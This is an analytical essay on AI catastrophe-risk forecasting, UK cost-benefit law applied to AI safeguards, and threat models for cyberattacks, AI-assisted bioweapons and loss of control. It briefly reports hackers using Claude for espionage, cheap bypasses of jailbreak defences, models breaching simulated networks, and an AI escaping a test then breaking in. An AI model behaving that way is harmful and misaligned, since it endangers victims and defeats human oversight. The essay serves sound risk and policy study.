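Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has grounds for any particular probability of extinction, which is a stronger objection than that experts disagree. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that if the restriction relies on a forecast, somebody must be able to justify the forecast. They know of only three ways to do that.

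Forecasters can estimate a risk from a set of similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. A car insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For extinction by AI, people have proposed using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it, which are the questions forecasters are most uncertain about.

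A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have recorded. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers have tried to estimate the computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions behind these estimates far shakier than those about asteroids, and the assumptions have no bearing on loss of control.

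That leaves personal judgement, which people might reasonably trust if the forecaster had a good record of predicting similar events. A record on other kinds of events doesn't count. If someone who had called every election correctly predicted that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good forecasting record can hide a large error about rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. The logarithmic score rates each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. How many forecasts would it take for F's better score to show?

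1. Only about 1 event in 100 has a true probability below the floor, so G goes wrong on a fraction ε of events.
2. On those events, F's expected advantage is itself only about the size of ε. Averaged over all events, it is about ε², or one ten-thousandth of a point.
3. Luck affects the scores far more. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so the average over *N* events has a standard deviation of √(0.1/*N*).
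4. For F's advantage to stand out, √(0.1/*N*) must be much smaller than ε². That takes a number of forecasts on the order of 1/ε⁴, which is a hundred million.

With the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome, the number is on the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

The set-up exaggerates the difficulty, although the arithmetic is right. F and G predict different events, so luck affects each score separately. If they predicted the same events, most of that luck would cancel out, and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough. An evaluator could also ignore average scores and look only at the forecasts of 1%. Someone who gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events expects about three of them to happen. If none does, her forecasts are probably too high, because that result would have only a 5% chance if they were right. Nobody has 300 events resembling extinction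 by AI to test her on, which is the reference class problem again.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score encourages caution as well, because its penalty is infinite for a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low because, in their view, those who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. They recommend that governments choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible, and that governments reject restrictions on AI development.

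### Replies from forecasters and from Tokson

Forecasters mostly concede that their numbers are rough, but they say there is no alternative to forecasting. AI Impacts argues that every policy on a new technology is already a bet on the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess. An official who calls a risk "negligible" is also making a forecast, but a vaguer one. AI Impacts also says that there is little reason to think its forecasts are highly reliable, and that the right response is often to study the problem urgently. These arguments support treating the numbers as a reason to investigate, but they don't make the numbers precise enough to compare with a risk limit.

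Unlike forecasts of extinction, forecasts of AI's abilities can be checked, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept them as a proper use of forecasting. In two cases, experts underestimated how fast AI would progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026 (Klainerman 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected models to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, although models had already done so.

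A forecaster can misjudge the speed of AI progress and still be right about the dangers of AI, so these misses do not show that the estimates of catastrophe are too low. But the experts on the 2026 panel gave estimates of catastrophe at least five times higher for rapid progress than for slow, so any of them who now expects faster progress has a reason to raise their overall estimate.

The law professor Matthew Tokson replied directly to Narayanan and Kapoor in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He argues that extinction by AI seems unprecedented as a single event but can be split into three steps that have precedents: someone builds a system more capable than humans, the system's goals diverge from human ones, and the more capable party destroys the less capable. A forecaster can estimate the probability of the first step from fields where machines already outperform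 people, the second from AI systems that have misbehaved and companies that have failed to serve their owners, and the third from the many species that humans and invasive animals have wiped out. Multiplying the three probabilities gives an estimate for extinction by AI.

This shows that the estimates can have a reasoned basis, but it doesn't make them precise. If reasonable people could put the probability of each of the three steps anywhere between 10% and 90%, the product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%, a range wider than the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. The steps can also depend on one another in ways that a forecaster misses. titotal recalls that in 2015 the election analyst Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of several stages. Silver later acknowledged that this was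 far too low. The stages were probably not independent, since a candidate strong enough to survive one was likely to survive the next.

Tokson's other argument does not need a precise figure. Where a technology poses a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe and nobody can calculate the odds, he favours a maximin strategy, choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He points out that governments already act on climate change and pandemics without exact probabilities, though he grants that the uncertainty about AI is greater. But judging a risk "nontrivial" still requires a rough estimate of its probability. Without that condition, maximin would justify precautions against any disaster that someone can imagine. To show that AI meets the condition, Tokson cites a majority of AI experts who put the risk at 10% or more, but only one version of the AI Impacts question had a median that high.

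### Why unreliable numbers do not show that the risk is low

A reader's comment beneath Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small, or that restrictions on AI development "are likely to increase" it, as Narayanan and Kapoor write. They could answer that it is easier to tell whether a policy raises or lowers a risk than to measure the risk, just as a doctor may know that smoking raises a patient's chance of cancer without knowing what that chance is. That is fair, but campaigners for restrictions can make the same argument. Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

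Ignorance does not show that a risk is high either. titotal describes a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and, wanting to be humble, gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his guess is roughly 700 times too high. Neither a developer nor its critics can therefore cite the weakness of AI risk estimates as evidence about whether its models are safe.

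### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks part of the problem is asking for a probability at all. A single figure combines randomness, such as which face of a die will land upwards, with ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the faces. He argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophes comes much more from ignorance than from randomness.

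His example is a six-sided die. One side has a star, two are blank, and nobody has seen the other three. He asks how likely a star is on the next roll.

- The known star is one face in six. Lohn calls this the Belief in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, and it is 1/6 or about 17%.
- Two faces are certainly blank, but the other four might all have stars. The Plausibility of a star is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it, so it is 4/6 or about 67%.
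- One of the three visible faces has a star. Someone who assumes that the hidden faces are similar would put the probability at 1/3, or about 33%.

The gap between 17% and 67% is due entirely to the hidden faces. If someone revealed them, the three numbers would be the same.

The same method works for an expert's opinion about AI. Lohn divides it into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it will not (*N*) and ignorance (*I*), which must add up to 1. Belief is *C*, Plausibility is *C* + *I*, and the probability is *C*/(*C* + *N*). For the die, the triplet [*C*, *N*, *I*] is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. An expert who says "25%", like the concerned group, could have either of these triplets in mind:

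| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75) = 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.001/(0.001 + 0.003) = 25% |

Two experts can both put the probability of catastrophe at 25% for different reasons. One claims to know everything relevant and thinks a catastrophe probably won't happen, while the other has almost no evidence either way and cannot rule one out. A minister who hears only "25%" cannot tell whether she has been given an estimate to act on or a reason to pay for research.

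Lohn shows that the sceptics and the concerned group could have the same evidence for a catastrophe. The triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives the sceptics' 0.1%, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives the concerned group's 25%. The groups would then disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much is unknown. Lohn doubts that this describes the real groups, whose reasons suggest that they differ over the evidence for a catastrophe too. Nobody asked them the question that would settle this.

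The method also has problems. The two triplets for 25% match only because Lohn's formula ignores *I*, which assumes that the unknown evidence would look like the known. Splitting the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe is at least as natural, and would turn the second triplet into a probability of about 50%. Combining experts' estimates can also give very different results. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Their combined Belief is 32% if they are ignorant about the rest, but only 3% or 4%, depending on the rule, if they are certain of safety for the rest. He concedes that this variation is an important shortcoming, and that experts asked for Belief and Plausibility are still trying "to quantify the unknowable".

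Plausibility is also high for anything that nobody has evidence against, so a figure of 99.7% may mean only that nobody has looked for such evidence. The most useful part of Lohn's proposal, which needs no formula, is that policymakers should ask experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it will not.

### The effect on the three kinds of finding

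The dispute most weakens a finding of excessive risk, which requires an estimate of the risk left after safeguards. Experts disagree about that risk, and researchers in most of these studies asked only how likely a catastrophe was, leaving respondents to imagine what developers and governments would do to prevent one. Saeri and colleagues came closest with their "pragmatic mitigations", but they deliberately described these only briefly, as cost-effective efforts to address the risks, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. None of the studies estimates the risk that remains after, for example, Anthropic's or xAI's safeguards. The AI Safety Index reviewers who accused Anthropic and OpenAI of excessive risk therefore cannot support the charge with these figures.

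A finding that safeguards are inadequate could still stand if even the lowest credible estimate of the risk were above the limit. Estimates of near-term extinction risk don't meet that condition, since titotal shows that AI experts' answers for a five-year period ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. It is easier to imagine estimates meeting it for an event that kills fifty people, but a reviewer would still have to show how much of that risk a given developer's models add.

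A finding that measures are missing is much less affected by disputed probabilities, because it needs only a rough idea of the risk. Even a 250-fold disagreement about the probability of extinction matters little to the case for an inexpensive measure that also guards against the smaller disasters that experts and superforecasters both expect.

The dispute does not weaken a finding that the adequacy of safeguards is unproven, provided there is good reason to think the hazard is real. Lohn's second question, about how strong the evidence is that no catastrophe will happen, is close to the question a reviewer asks a developer. An expert whose triplet is nearly all ignorance has no such evidence to offer, and if the developer has none either, it has not shown that its safeguards are sufficient.

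## How likely a catastrophe must be before a safeguard is worth its cost

A safeguard is worth its cost if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than a break-even amount, which is smaller for cheaper safeguards. People who disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophe can therefore still agree that a cheap safeguard is justified, as long as they all think it would reduce the risk by more than that amount.

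### The break-even formula

In symbols, the test in *Edwards* lets a duty-holder refuse a measure only if

*C* > *D* × Δ*p* × *L*.

*C* is the annual cost of the measure, Δ*p* is how much it cuts the annual probability of the disaster, and *L* is the monetary loss if the disaster happens. Multiplying Δ*p* by *L* gives the average loss the measure prevents each year. The disproportion factor, *D*, is how many times larger than this benefit the cost must be before the duty-holder may refuse the measure. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views for pipeline operators, states the same test as a ratio of costs to benefits.

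The measure breaks even when the two sides are equal. Dividing both by *D* × *L* gives the break-even cut in probability:

Δ*p*\* = *C* / (*D* × *L*).

Suppose a safety valve costs a chemical plant £20,000 a year and an explosion would cost £50 million. With *D* = 1, the valve breaks even if it cuts the annual chance of an explosion by 1 in 2,500. With *D* = 10, a cut of 1 in 25,000 is enough. One engineer thinks the valve would cut the chance by 1 in 1,000, and another thinks 1 in 100. The firm must fit the valve whichever of them is right.

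The formula uses the amount by which a safeguard reduces the probability of catastrophe, so a safeguard that halves a risk of 1 in 1,000 may be worth its cost, while one that has no effect on a 10% risk is not. To conclude that a needed safeguard is missing, a reviewer needs only good reason to think that it would reduce the probability by more than Δ*p*\*.

### What British regulators say about disproportion

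The courts have given no authoritative guidance on how to set *D*. HSE's rules of thumb go back to its evidence to the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. HSE suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it suggested about 2 if the risk is low and 10 if it is high. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered major-hazard sites such as chemical works until HSE withdrew it, also mentioned 10 as an upper value. If a risk was above the tolerable limit, operators had to reduce it almost regardless of cost.

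Under *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a 2025 guide from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, an operator may count the cost of buying and installing a measure, the training it requires, and the profit lost while a power station is shut. If the station was going to shut for maintenance anyway, only the extra days count. HSE also deducts any savings the measure brings the operator. Whether the operator can afford the measure is irrelevant. A frontier developer under these rules could count the revenue it would lose by delaying a release, but it couldn't argue that it couldn't afford the safeguard.

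HSE does not accept cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument for refusing a measure, and does not let firms use it to undermine good practice. ONR adds that such analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering. One reason for caution is that the inputs are often poor. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, another withdrawn guide for major-hazard inspectors, warned that estimates of how often an accident will happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

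HSE therefore expects firms to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer changes, particularly if they are using the analysis to reject a measure. The break-even formula is a quick way to check this because it gives the value of Δ*p* at which the answer changes.

Some of this may change. HSE was reviewing its 2001 guidelines for inspectors by June 2025, but it does not seem to have published a new version yet. For the nuclear industry, a government taskforce recommended in November 2025 dropping the word "grossly", so that the test would be whether a measure is proportionate. The law firm Burges Salmon traces this recommendation to *Quantum v Baker*, in which a judge called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised to define the term in legislation for nuclear employers by the end of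 the year. But *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that by late September the government was more than 90 days late with some of its promised definitions of risk.

If "grossly" is dropped, *D* will presumably fall to near 1. A safeguard that passes at *D* = 1 needs no special rule in favour of safety, so *D* = 1 is the fairest starting point for AI.

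### A forecast of AI-assisted epidemics

Applying the formula to an AI risk requires an estimate of how much a safeguard would help. For its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute sought such estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 generalist forecasters. They estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then revised their estimates for 13 scenarios about what language models could do.

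The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% for the year, and at 1.5% if a model matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which models had already done.

The institute asked about safeguards in a different scenario, in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the annual risk in that scenario at 1.25%, or 0.4% with a package of safeguards. According to the institute's memo on *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the package requires frontier models to be proprietary, so that nobody can download the weights, and to have safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. It also requires companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

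The forecast cut is therefore 1.25% − 0.4% = 0.85 percentage points. The better-known 1.5% comes from a different scenario than the 0.4%, so the 1.1-point difference between them is not the forecast cut.

### The package and the pause

Let each death averted be worth $10 million, an illustrative figure. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths is then a loss of $1 trillion, leaving out illness and economic damage. Suppose also that the package costs $100 million a year. With *D* = 1,

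Δ*p*\* = $100 million / $1 trillion = 0.0001,

or 0.01 percentage points. The forecast cut is 85 times larger. With *D* = 10, the break-even cut falls to 0.001 points and the forecast cut is 850 times larger.

The $100 million figure is invented, and the true cost could be much higher, especially for companies that would have to stop giving their models away. Anyone with a better figure can use it instead. At *D* = 1, a cut of 0.85 points justifies any cost up to $8.5 billion a year.

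To be worth its cost, a pause in AI development that cost $500 billion a year would have to cut the annual probability of this epidemic by 50 percentage points at *D* = 1, or by 5 points at *D* = 10. The entire risk in the experts' scenario is 1.25%, so preventing this epidemic would not by itself justify the pause, even if the pause removed the risk completely.

However, the smallest epidemic that the study counts kills 100,000 people, and a larger one can change whether the pause is worth its cost. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. In his model, if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped attackers plan, the annual probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. He estimates that this increase amounts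 to 12,000 expected deaths, or about $100 billion, a year.

A $500 billion pause that prevented all of those deaths would still fail the test at *D* = 1. At *D* = 10 it would pass, because the test would require spending up to $1 trillion a year to prevent those deaths. Righetti's uncertainty is wide enough that the pause could also pass at *D* = 1. His 90% range for expected deaths with this kind of AI is 1,200 to 305,000 a year, or $12 billion to about $3 trillion at $10 million per death.

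The package is much less sensitive. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model, and their median estimates imply about 6,000 extra deaths a year, half his figure. At $10 million each, those deaths amount to a $60 billion loss, so a $100 million package would only have to prevent one in 600 of them to justify its cost.

### Uncertainty about whether the safeguard works

A critic could say that this just moves the guesswork from the probability of an epidemic to the effect of the safeguard. Δ*p* is the risk *p* multiplied by *e*, the share of the risk that the safeguard removes, and nobody has measured *e* for an epidemic either. The 0.85-point cut is a forecast by the same experts who forecast the risk.

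The criticism is right, but at a risk of 1.25% and *D* = 1, the package would still be worth its cost if the experts had overestimated its effect 80-fold. Their figures imply that it removes 68% of the risk, and it needs to remove only 0.8% of the risk to break even.

A real safeguard could be that bad. Defences that an attacker can bypass for less than $300, like the two that FAR.AI found, may stop very few people serious about making a weapon. The headline figures also combine two measures that different companies would carry out. If screening by DNA suppliers provides nearly all the benefit, an AI developer's own safeguards may be worth much less than 0.85 points.

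Researchers can test how well a safeguard works without waiting for a disaster, because they can attack it as often as they like. We can therefore expect a developer to have tried a measure before refusing it on the grounds that it wouldn't work.

### Tiny probabilities and huge losses

The formula has no lower limit on probability, so a large enough loss can justify almost any expense. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises to bring him a fortune tomorrow. The man doesn't believe him, but if he decides by multiplying probabilities by payoffs, the stranger can make handing over the wallet look like a good bet by promising a large enough fortune. Philosophers call this reasoning fanaticism.

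Human extinction raises the same problem. Eight billion deaths at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, several hundred times what the world economy produces in a year. With *D* = 1, the $500 billion pause would break even if it cut the annual probability of extinction by 1 in 160,000. Counting the loss of a trillion future people as well lowers that threshold to 1 in 20 million. The estimates of near-term extinction that titotal collected are so far apart that, depending on which is right, the pause is worth far less or far more than it costs.

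British regulators use cut-offs to avoid this problem. ONR expects operators to assess only reasonably foreseeable risks. HSE's withdrawn guidance for major-hazard sites in effect set *D* to zero for risks already "broadly acceptable", provided the operator followed good practice. HSE still expected operators to consider obvious and cheap measures.

Such a line is hard to draw for catastrophes. A 1.25% annual chance of 100,000 deaths, spread over the world's population, gives each person about a 1 in 6 million chance of dying. That is far less than the risk of crossing the road, one of ONR's examples of a broadly acceptable risk. A cut-off for individual risk would therefore exclude the epidemic. HSE addressed this by considering societal risk, the chance of many deaths at once, separately and requiring a measure if either kind of risk justified it. A cut-off for each developer also doesn't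 limit their combined risk, since ten companies could each add a risk just below the line.

A better reason to distrust very small probabilities is that nobody can tell whether a measure raises or lowers them. One person says that a pause would cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 20 million, and another says it would raise the chance by the same amount because less careful developers would catch up. Neither has evidence that could distinguish a change that small from no change, and a huge *L* magnifies both claims equally. The case for the package relies instead on a cut of 0.85 percentage points a year, or about 1 in 120, which is well within the range of probabilities that insurers deal with.

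### Forgone benefits and displaced risk

So far *C* has included only the duty-holder's costs. This is roughly how the British test works, since ONR excludes sacrifices that fall outside the operator's business. That may be reasonable for a valve, but a pause in AI would also harm patients who have to wait longer for a new drug. The developer's lost revenue reflects some of this harm, since customers pay for what they value, but probably not all of it.

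A pause in AI could cause deaths as well as prevent them. If it delayed treatments that would have saved 12,000 people a year, that would cancel the whole benefit of preventing the extra deaths in Righetti's central estimate. The UK government says nuclear regulation has a similar problem because it cannot take account of nuclear power's climate benefits. It plans to let the Office for Nuclear Regulation consider climate, economic growth and national security in its decisions. A government considering a pause in AI would also have to take such wider effects into account.

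A safeguard can also move a risk somewhere else. In HSE's example, a factory stops storing a dangerous chemical in bulk and uses drums instead. The neighbours are safer, but workers now face the danger of changing the drums. The factory must subtract this added risk from the benefit, but only to the extent that it controls the risk. An AI developer does not control its rivals, so under this rule it could ignore attackers who switch to a competitor's model, though a policymaker could not.

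The package could be worth its cost even if displacement were large. If nine-tenths of the forecast cut disappeared because attackers went elsewhere, the remaining 0.085 points would still be 8.5 times the break-even cut at *D* = 1. The study's package also limits displacement by covering all frontier models, so a company that adopts the same safeguards alone can't expect the full 0.85 points. Displacement could be much worse for a pause. If only careful developers stop and others overtake them, Δ*p* could be negative, and multiplying the benefit by 10 would then not justify the pause.

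### Which measures pass across the range

Medians don't show how much forecasters disagree. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a later survey that asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to estimate the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more. The median fell only to 0.2% after respondents learned that language models had given novices no significant help in a laboratory trial.

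The table shows the share of the total risk a measure would have to remove to break even, for three annual costs and a loss of $1 trillion. "Fails" means that the measure would not break even if it removed all of the risk.

| Annual risk | *D* | $100 million | $10 billion | $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (lower quartile) | 1 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 0.005% (lower quartile) | 10 | 20% | Fails | Fails |
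| 0.3% (median) | 1 | 3.3% | Fails | Fails |
| 0.3% (median) | 10 | 0.33% | 33% | Fails |
| 1% (upper quartile) | 1 | 1% | 100% | Fails |
| 1% (upper quartile) | 10 | 0.1% | 10% | Fails |

Even the $100 million package isn't justified on every forecast. A forecaster at the lower quartile puts the expected cost of the whole risk at only $50 million a year, so at *D* = 1 she would reject a package that costs twice that. She should still accept a measure that costs $1 million a year and removes 2% of the risk. If an outside check of a company's safety tests met that description, forecasters whose risk estimates differ 200-fold could all agree that a developer without one had left out a reasonably practicable safeguard.

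These percentages somewhat understate the share of AI risk that safeguards must remove, because Parry and colleagues also count accidental releases, such as laboratory leaks. If AI is responsible for only a tenth of the median forecaster's 0.3%, the $100 million package has to remove a third of that tenth at *D* = 1, rather than 3.3%. A third is still below the 68% that the experts in the earlier study expected in a world where AI had made the danger much greater.

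Better estimates would help most with measures that cost around $10 billion a year, as long delays to a major release might. Whether these are worth their cost depends on both the probability and the choice of *D*, so a disagreement about either can change the result. The pause isn't worth its cost in any row because the table assumes a loss of $1 trillion. Justifying it requires considering much larger disasters, including extinction, for which the estimates are least reliable.

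## Threat models that have not been validated

An expert who puts the annual chance of an AI-assisted epidemic at 1.25% must have some idea, or threat model, of how AI could help to cause one. Premise 3 says that nobody has validated the threat models for AI catastrophes. Whether this is true depends on how much evidence validation requires. It could require any of the following:

1. Somebody has shown that each step is possible, perhaps in separate experiments.
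2. Somebody has shown that the steps join up, by carrying them out in sequence.
3. The harm has occurred.

Even if each step in a threat model is possible on its own, the full sequence may not be. One person may know how to get into a bank and another how to open its safe, but they can't rob it unless they work together.

If a threat model is validated only once the harm has occurred, Premise 3 is true. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and no AI model has yet caused either. On the weaker meanings of "validated", the evidence varies widely between threat models.

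| Threat model | Are the steps possible? | Do they join up? | Harm so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes, up to the break-in | Yes, in simulations and real break-ins | Intrusions, far short of catastrophe |
| Biological weapon | Partly, with the best evidence from work on a computer | Not shown | None known |
| Loss of control | Some of the early ones | Only an escape from a test followed by a break-in | A breach at another company |

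### Cyberattacks

In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Claude did most of the work, though it sometimes reported login details that did not work. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American consultancy Booz Allen, calls this the first large-scale spying campaign carried out almost entirely by AI. It adds that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese hackers had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in one Asian country.

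Official warnings grew more urgent during autumn 2026. On 3 November, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), predicted an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that software companies were finding far more vulnerabilities, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them. Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting "multiple critical infrastructure sectors" around the world since at least October, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

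AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The agency thinks ordinary good security would prevent nearly everything it has seen. It finds the current tools noisy and so easy to detect, but warns that later ones may not be.

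One of these tools, ARTEX, began as open-source software for testing a network's defences. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Hacker News, describes how attackers abused it within weeks of its release in July. ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but 8,427 of its control panels were later found exposed on the internet, and about nine in ten of them had first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to researchers. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

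The best models can do more than these attackers have done so far. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks for them to attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke through its hardest network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The network had stronger security than AISI's earlier ones, and its designers had not planted a way in. This is evidence that a model can complete the full sequence of steps, at least in simulation, for something close to Meta's scenario, in which a model breaks into a well-defended corporate network by itself. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what customers could get the models to do.

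To cause a catastrophe, attackers who break into a system would still have to use their access to do damage on a huge scale, faster than the victims could recover. The FBI includes government and law enforcement in "critical infrastructure", so copying a police database counts as an attack on it even if it causes no outage. The FBI did not name any victims or say how many incidents there had been. In NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure were still a forecast, expected within two years.

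That last step has already happened without AI, on a smaller scale. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that spread from Ukraine and wiped computers around the world. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion, which is ten times xAI's threshold for severe misuse but well below OpenAI's. So for harm on the scale of xAI's threshold, the cyber threat model requires only that AI make possible, or more frequent, something people have already done.

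It is less clear how much of this a frontier developer could prevent. The NCSC attributes the low cost of the new attacks largely to attack tools combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. A developer can act against the resellers by checking who its customers are, but it has no control over another company's open model.

### Biological weapons

History supports part of the threat model for AI-assisted biological attacks. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin and failed with both, which shows that some people want to commit such attacks. The threat model also includes the claim that a language model could supply the skill these people lack, and researchers have tested this claim on volunteers.

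The largest effects come from tests on paper or on a computer. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 (system card, 2025), small groups wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. Zhang, Knight and colleagues note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to place Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

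Zhang and colleagues ran a broader study with 57 novices, who worked on eight sets of biology problems, some for as long as 13 hours. Novices with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with models beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts also attempted. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. About nine in ten participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

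These gains may not all carry over to would-be attackers. Only ten people did the written problems, and some participants had experience testing language models. More importantly, the participants did no hands-on work, and someone who can choose the right explanation for why a cell culture died may still kill the next one.

The research group Active Site therefore ran a randomised trial in a laboratory with 153 people who had almost no experience of working in one (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Participants worked alone for eight weeks in summer 2025 on tasks that imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

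Four of the 77 participants with access to models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The trial therefore found no significant gain on this, its main measure. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with models got further on 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

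A later analysis suggests that both bad advice and poor laboratory technique held the novices back. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and assemble them. The original analysis counted 56 participants with models as choosing the right pieces, but many of them had ordered both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right pieces and the right method. Twelve participants succeeded, which is 41% of those 29 but only 21% of the 56, so the original count overstated how often participants failed at the bench.

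Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled these participants. Nobody has rerun the trial with today's models, and fewer than 41% of all novices might succeed with them, since the 29 who got the planning right may also have been the most careful workers.

As of December 2026, the null result is still good evidence that high scores on biology tests can exaggerate how much a model helps in a laboratory. We can infer very little from it about how much current models help, because the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect even from the 2025 models, and those models have since been overtaken. Because a new model will usually be at least as capable as an old one, a large gain with an old model would be a reason to worry about a new one, but an old model's failure to help gives only weak reassurance.

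Current models still struggle with some laboratory decisions. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave five AI agents the records from 20 real points in drug and genomics research and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed, but a novice wouldn't know which hint to give.

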